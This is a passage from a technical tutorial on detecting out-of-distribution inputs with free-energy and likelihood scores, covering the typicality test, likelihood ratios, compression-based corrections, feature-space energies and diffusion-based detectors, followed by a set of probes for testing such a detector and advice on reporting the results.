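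The typicality test also works on groups of inputs. It averages their free energies and compares the average with F̄. To set the threshold, the program repeatedly draws groups of the same size from held-out normal data. Using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, with about 1% false alarms, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every group of ten. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, 42% corresponds to a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations, and a test on single images would catch only about 19%.

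Grouping inputs helps only if the unusual ones arrive together. With the same shift, a group of nine normal images and one house number would raise an alarm only about 2% of the time.

Some sources also have almost the same free energies as the normal data. A Glow model trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs nearly the same distribution of scores as faces, and the photographs' average score was closer to F̄ than the held-out faces' average. No correction that uses only F can reliably separate such sources from the normal data.

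Zhang and colleagues reject the typical set explanation but accept that the typicality test can help. If a model overestimates the density of strange images, those images' scores will be far from the average for normal images, whatever their true density.

### Comparing with a background model

A likelihood ratio compares the model of normal data with a second model, p₀, that describes more general inputs. For two energy-based models, the score is

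R(v) = F(v) − F₀(v)

which equals −log(p(v)/p₀(v)) up to a constant. This score does not depend on the scale of the data, because a change of coordinates y = f(x) divides both densities by the same factor:

p_Y(y) / p₀_Y(y) = [p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|] / [p₀(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|] = p(x) / p₀(x)

The user must now justify a choice of background instead of a choice of scale. In the earlier server example, normal gaps between requests have a mean of 1 second. The table gives −log(p/p₀) for two exponential backgrounds, with higher values for more unusual gaps.

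| Gap in seconds | Background mean 10 seconds | Background mean 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.29 | 2.21 |
| 1 | −1.40 | −6.70 |
| 5 | 2.20 | −42.70 |

The slow background makes long gaps look unusual, and the fast one makes rapid bursts look unusual. Both rankings stay the same if the engineer records the logarithm of the gap instead.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled score rather than a patch. If p₀ is the true distribution of anomalies, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test catches more of them at the same false-alarm rate. This guarantee depends on having the right p₀, which users of an anomaly detector usually don't know.

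Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second, background model without collecting any anomalies. They trained it on copies of the training inputs in which they had randomly replaced some of the values, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys detailed structure but preserves general statistics, such as how much of an image is black. If both models learn those statistics equally well, taking the ratio of their likelihoods removes the effect of those statistics.

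| Normal data | OOD data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| DNA from 10 classes of bacteria | DNA from 60 classes discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The DNA test is the most realistic and has the smallest gain. The plain likelihood depended heavily on how many of a sequence's letters were G or C, which varies widely between bacteria but is weak evidence of whether a class is new. The ratio removed most of that dependence. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage using OOD data kept out of the final test, so a user with no examples of anomalies might do less well.

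The ratio fails when an anomaly is as improbable under the background as under the normal model. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses an untuned language model as the background for a fine-tuned one. On two collections of spam messages, the plain likelihood did better than the ratio when the models' training data contained no spam. Spammers deliberately misspell words to avoid filters. A general language model presumably gives such spellings a low probability too, so dividing by that probability removes much of the evidence that the message is unusual.

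### Subtracting a compression estimate

Serrà and colleagues use an image compressor as the background. If D is the number of pixel values and L(v) is the compressed size in bits divided by D, their score is, up to a constant,

S(v) = F(v) / (D log 2) − L(v)

Dividing by log 2 converts nats to bits. A compressor that needs b bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of 2^−b, so the corrected score is another likelihood ratio. The correction is meant to offset the low free energy of simple images. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size was between −0.90 and −0.96, and compressed size alone ranked images about as well as the likelihood did.

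The table gives AUROCs for the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, using the FLIF compressor for the corrected score.

| Images | Likelihood | Two-sided | Complexity-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| CelebA faces | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | – | 0.618 |

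Unlike the two-sided test, the correction improved detection of both simple and complex images, but the last row suggests that the results may overstate the gains. CIFAR-10 test images come from the normal source, so their AUROC should be 0.5. It is 0.618 because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the normal inputs, which the model had fitted unusually well. Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 therefore reflects only that the model had not seen those images before. With PixelCNN++, which showed almost no such effect, the corrected score reached only 0.535 on CIFAR-100.

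The choice of compressor can also greatly affect the results. For a Glow model trained on clothing, the AUROC on handwritten digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. FLIF is the strongest compressor of the three, but JPEG2000 did better on house numbers with the CIFAR-10 model. Someone without labelled anomalies has no sure way to choose a compressor. Tabular data are also a problem because a general-purpose compressor may capture little of the structure in a short record.

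*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models and proposed a similar correction.

### Fitting an energy to learned features

An energy model can also score the internal features of a trained classifier instead of pixels. Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a Gaussian for each class and add a learned residual. For a feature vector z, the energy is

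E(z) = −log Σ_c exp(−½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_c)) + E_θ(z)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, C is a covariance matrix that all classes share, and E_θ is a small neural network. The formula resembles the quadratic and structural terms of a Gaussian RBM, but C can represent strong correlations, so there is no variance floor.

The Gaussian part addresses two failures of energy training. It makes the energy rise far from the data, and it places a centre at every class even if the sampling chains cannot move between classes. The chains start from Gaussian samples, and a penalty on the square of the residual E_θ keeps it from outweighing the Gaussian part.

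In *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lafon, Rambour and Thome (2024) removed each part in turn. The table gives FPR95, with textures and house numbers as the far-OOD images.

| Normal data and energy | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian only | 51.8% | 46.8% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10, learned energy only | 44.5% | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 47.5% | 41.0% | 8.7% |
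| CIFAR-100, Gaussian only | 84.2% | 86.2% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-100, learned energy only | 80.9% | 85.3% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-100, both | 82.9% | 85.2% | 27.0% |

The Gaussian part helps most with far-OOD images, particularly on CIFAR-100, where the learned energy alone accepted 63% of them. On CIFAR-10, combining the two is a compromise, and the learned energy alone had a lower average FPR95. The combined model still accepted over 80% of near-OOD images on CIFAR-100, too many for practical use.

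The 2023 paper also averages three corrected energies, one of which starts from the logit energy. This lowered the average FPR95 from 32.6% for the logit energy to 23.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 57.7% to 34.4% on ImageNet. But when CIFAR-100 was the normal data and CIFAR-10 the OOD data, FPR95 rose from 80.6% to 83.7%. The method can't recover information that the classifier discarded, because two inputs with the same feature vector have the same energy, however carefully the density is fitted.

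### Detection from diffusion dynamics

Most of these results date from before 2025. The newest comparison is by Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, who detect OOD images from the behaviour of a diffusion model. Their program adds noise to an image at many levels t and records the noise ε_t that the model predicts at each one. It then computes two numbers:

f₁ = Σ_t |ε_t|²

f₂ = Σ_t |ε_{t+1} − ε_t|²

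The program does the same for about 100 normal images, and scores a new image by its distance from theirs:

s = −T log Σ_i exp(−|f − f_i| / T)

where f contains the new image's two numbers and f_i those of the i-th normal image. This has the same form as a free energy, with normal images in place of hidden states and distances in place of energies. A new task needs new normal images but no retraining.

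Across 12 pairs of image collections, the average AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.580 for negative log-likelihood and 0.479 for Du and Mordatch's energy model. These comparisons exaggerate the advantage, because the older models were trained only on CIFAR-10, even in the tests where house numbers or faces were the normal data. Six of the 12 tests come from three pairs of collections, each tested in both directions. Likelihood scored 0.046 with CIFAR-10 as normal and house numbers as OOD, and 0.954 with the roles reversed. Any score that stays the same when the roles are reversed has to average about 0.5 over such a pair. DiffPath, an earlier method that also uses diffusion trajectories, reached 0.931 and is a much fairer comparison.

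Li and colleagues explain their results by saying that OOD images have higher f₁ and f₂ in any domain, but their own tests conflict with this. With one fixed diffusion model, the method detected house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs each as OOD against the other, with AUROCs of 0.951 and 0.973, and the two sets can't both have the higher values. The more likely explanation is that distance from the normal images catches values that are either too high or too low, as the two-sided test on F does.

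The next table lists AUROCs for the corrections, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The models and test procedures differ, so only large gaps in AUROC are informative.

| Method | House numbers | CelebA faces | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided test, Glow (2019) | 0.845 | 0.458 | 0.576 |
| Background ratio, PixelCNN++ (2019) | 0.930 | – | – |
| Complexity correction, Glow (2019) | 0.950 | 0.863 | 0.736 |
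| Three corrected feature energies (2023) | 0.998 | – | 0.902 |
| DiffPath (2024) | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 |
| Diffusion dynamics, about 100 normal images (2026) | 0.951 | 0.965 | 0.547 |

The 2026 method matches the 2019 complexity correction on house numbers and does better on faces, but it is close to guessing on CIFAR-100, where the feature energies do far better. Most of that advantage comes from the classifier, since the maximum softmax probability of the same network already reached 0.879. Labels seem to help more than any of the corrections when the unusual inputs come from a source similar to the training data.

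### Eight probes for a free energy detector

The finished detector still needs testing, even with these corrections. The user should set the threshold on held-out normal data, as described earlier, and then run every probe in the table. Each probe is a set of inputs built to expose one kind of failure.

| Probe | Failure it reveals | What a sound detector shows | What to inspect after a failure |
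|---|---|---|---|
| Constant or mean inputs | Simple inputs pass as normal | An alarm, unless normal data include such inputs | The lower end of the normal range of F |
| Random noise | Low-energy regions far from the data | An alarm almost every time | The structural term and the training chains |
| Inputs scaled up and down | F falls far from the data, or weak signals pass | Alarms at both extremes | Growth of the quadratic term against the structural term |
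| One extreme coordinate | A single fault disappears in the total | An alarm | That coordinate's share of the quadratic term |
| Columns shuffled independently | The model ignores dependence between columns | A clear rise in F | The structural term |
| Unseen combinations of known features | Hidden units cancel the penalty | A higher F than for the familiar combinations | The two terms separately |
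| Valid historical extremes | False alarms on rare events | No more alarms than the user accepts | The quadratic term |
| Inputs from a similar source | Two sources overlap in F | Separation, if the difference matters | The inputs or features that F ignores |

A deep energy network or a classifier has no separate quadratic and structural terms, but the user can inspect the outputs of the network's different layers or the classifier's individual logits.

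The scaling test multiplies each input's distance from the training mean by factors such as 0 (which gives the mean itself), 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10 and 100. The free energy F should keep rising at the large factors. This check is essential after replacing Gaussian units with heavy-tailed ones. The scaled inputs should go through the same preprocessing as real data, because clipping, ranking or binning may hide the change before it reaches the model.

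The **extreme-coordinate test** sets one value in a normal record to 5, 10 and then 20 standard deviations from its column's mean, and repeats this for each column. The results should include the smallest deviation that the detector catches half the time. If that deviation is too large to be useful, a separate limit on each column will help more than a better density model.

**Shuffled columns.** Shuffling each column separately across a set of records keeps every individual value but breaks the links between columns. The visible part of an RBM's free energy is a sum over columns, so its average over the set stays the same. Any change in the average F must come from the structural term, which makes shuffling a clean test of whether the hidden units have learned any dependence between columns.

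For the two thermometers with a correlation of 0.95, shuffling would raise the average energy under the correct Gaussian from 1.0 to 10.3 nats. A much smaller rise would suggest a problem with the variance floor or poor training.

Shuffling can't show whether the detector flags a new dependence between normally independent columns, such as when the two sensors in the earlier example start reporting the same value. A user who expects such faults needs a separate check on correlations over a window of readings.

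The most reliable way to test whether the score flags unseen combinations is to remove one known combination from the training data, such as high load at night, retrain the model, and score the removed records. A quicker way is to copy one group of columns from another record into a record and score the result. Many of these combinations will be harmless, so someone who knows the process has to decide which ones deserve an alarm.

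**Historical extremes** should be real events that an expert has confirmed as valid, from a period the training data do not cover. Unlike the other probes, this one penalizes false alarms, so a user cannot pass them all simply by lowering the threshold.

One test uses inputs from a source similar to the training data. Ren and colleagues divided their bacteria by date of discovery, which imitates what a deployed detector would face. A factory could use readings from a newly installed sensor in the same way. The user should expect weak results on this kind of test. Even with groups of 150 images, the typicality test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 groups under a model trained on CIFAR-10.

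Inputs that someone has deliberately chosen to score low are a harder test than natural ones.

### Running and reporting the tests

The report should give a separate result for each probe: the share of inputs that raised an alarm at the fixed threshold, the AUROC against held-out normal inputs, and the actual false-alarm rate. An average over the probes can mislead because almost every detector catches random noise, which raises the average. An AUROC far below 0.5 also matters, because a lower limit on F might catch those inputs.

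Each probe needs enough inputs to support the claim. If a detector catches all 100 inputs of one kind, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

The user should train the model with at least five random seeds and report the worst result as well as the average. A mean detection rate of 80% could come from five similar runs or from four perfect runs and one that missed every anomaly.

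The probes should not be used to choose the model, the correction or the threshold. If a probe is used this way, its result belongs with the validation results, and the final test needs a different probe of the same kind. For example, a user who chose a background model using constant images could use smooth colour gradients in the final test. Outliers used for energy fine-tuning should also not be reused as probes.

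The user should rerun all the probes after any change, including adding reconstruction error to the score, because the two-sided test that caught house numbers also made faces harder to detect. Extra checks can also add false alarms. An upper limit on F, a lower limit and a range check, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, can together flag up to 3% of normal inputs. To keep the total within 1%, the user can set each check's rate to a third of 1%. This loosens the limits, so the detector may miss anomalies it caught before.
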